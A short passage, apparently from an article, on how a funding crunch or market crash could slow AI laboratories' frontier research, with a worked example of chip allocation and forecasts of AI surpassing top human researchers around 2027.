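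Frontier training could slow more than the total suggests, because a company short of cash would favour work that customers pay for. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips for research and training and 40% to serve customers, and then has to double its sales to pay its bills. Serving customers would take 80% of its chips, leaving 20% for research and training. Research would then have a third of its earlier computing power and run at about 46% of its earlier speed, by the Gemini researcher's rule of thumb. But if a rival failed, the surviving laboratories might be able to rent its chips cheaply and hire its researchers.

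Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, before financing would become a constraint even if spending kept growing by 80% a year. A crash in early 2027 could delay that milestone by reducing the computing power available for experiments. A crash in 2029 would come too late to affect it, and by then AI might be finding better algorithms with less money.
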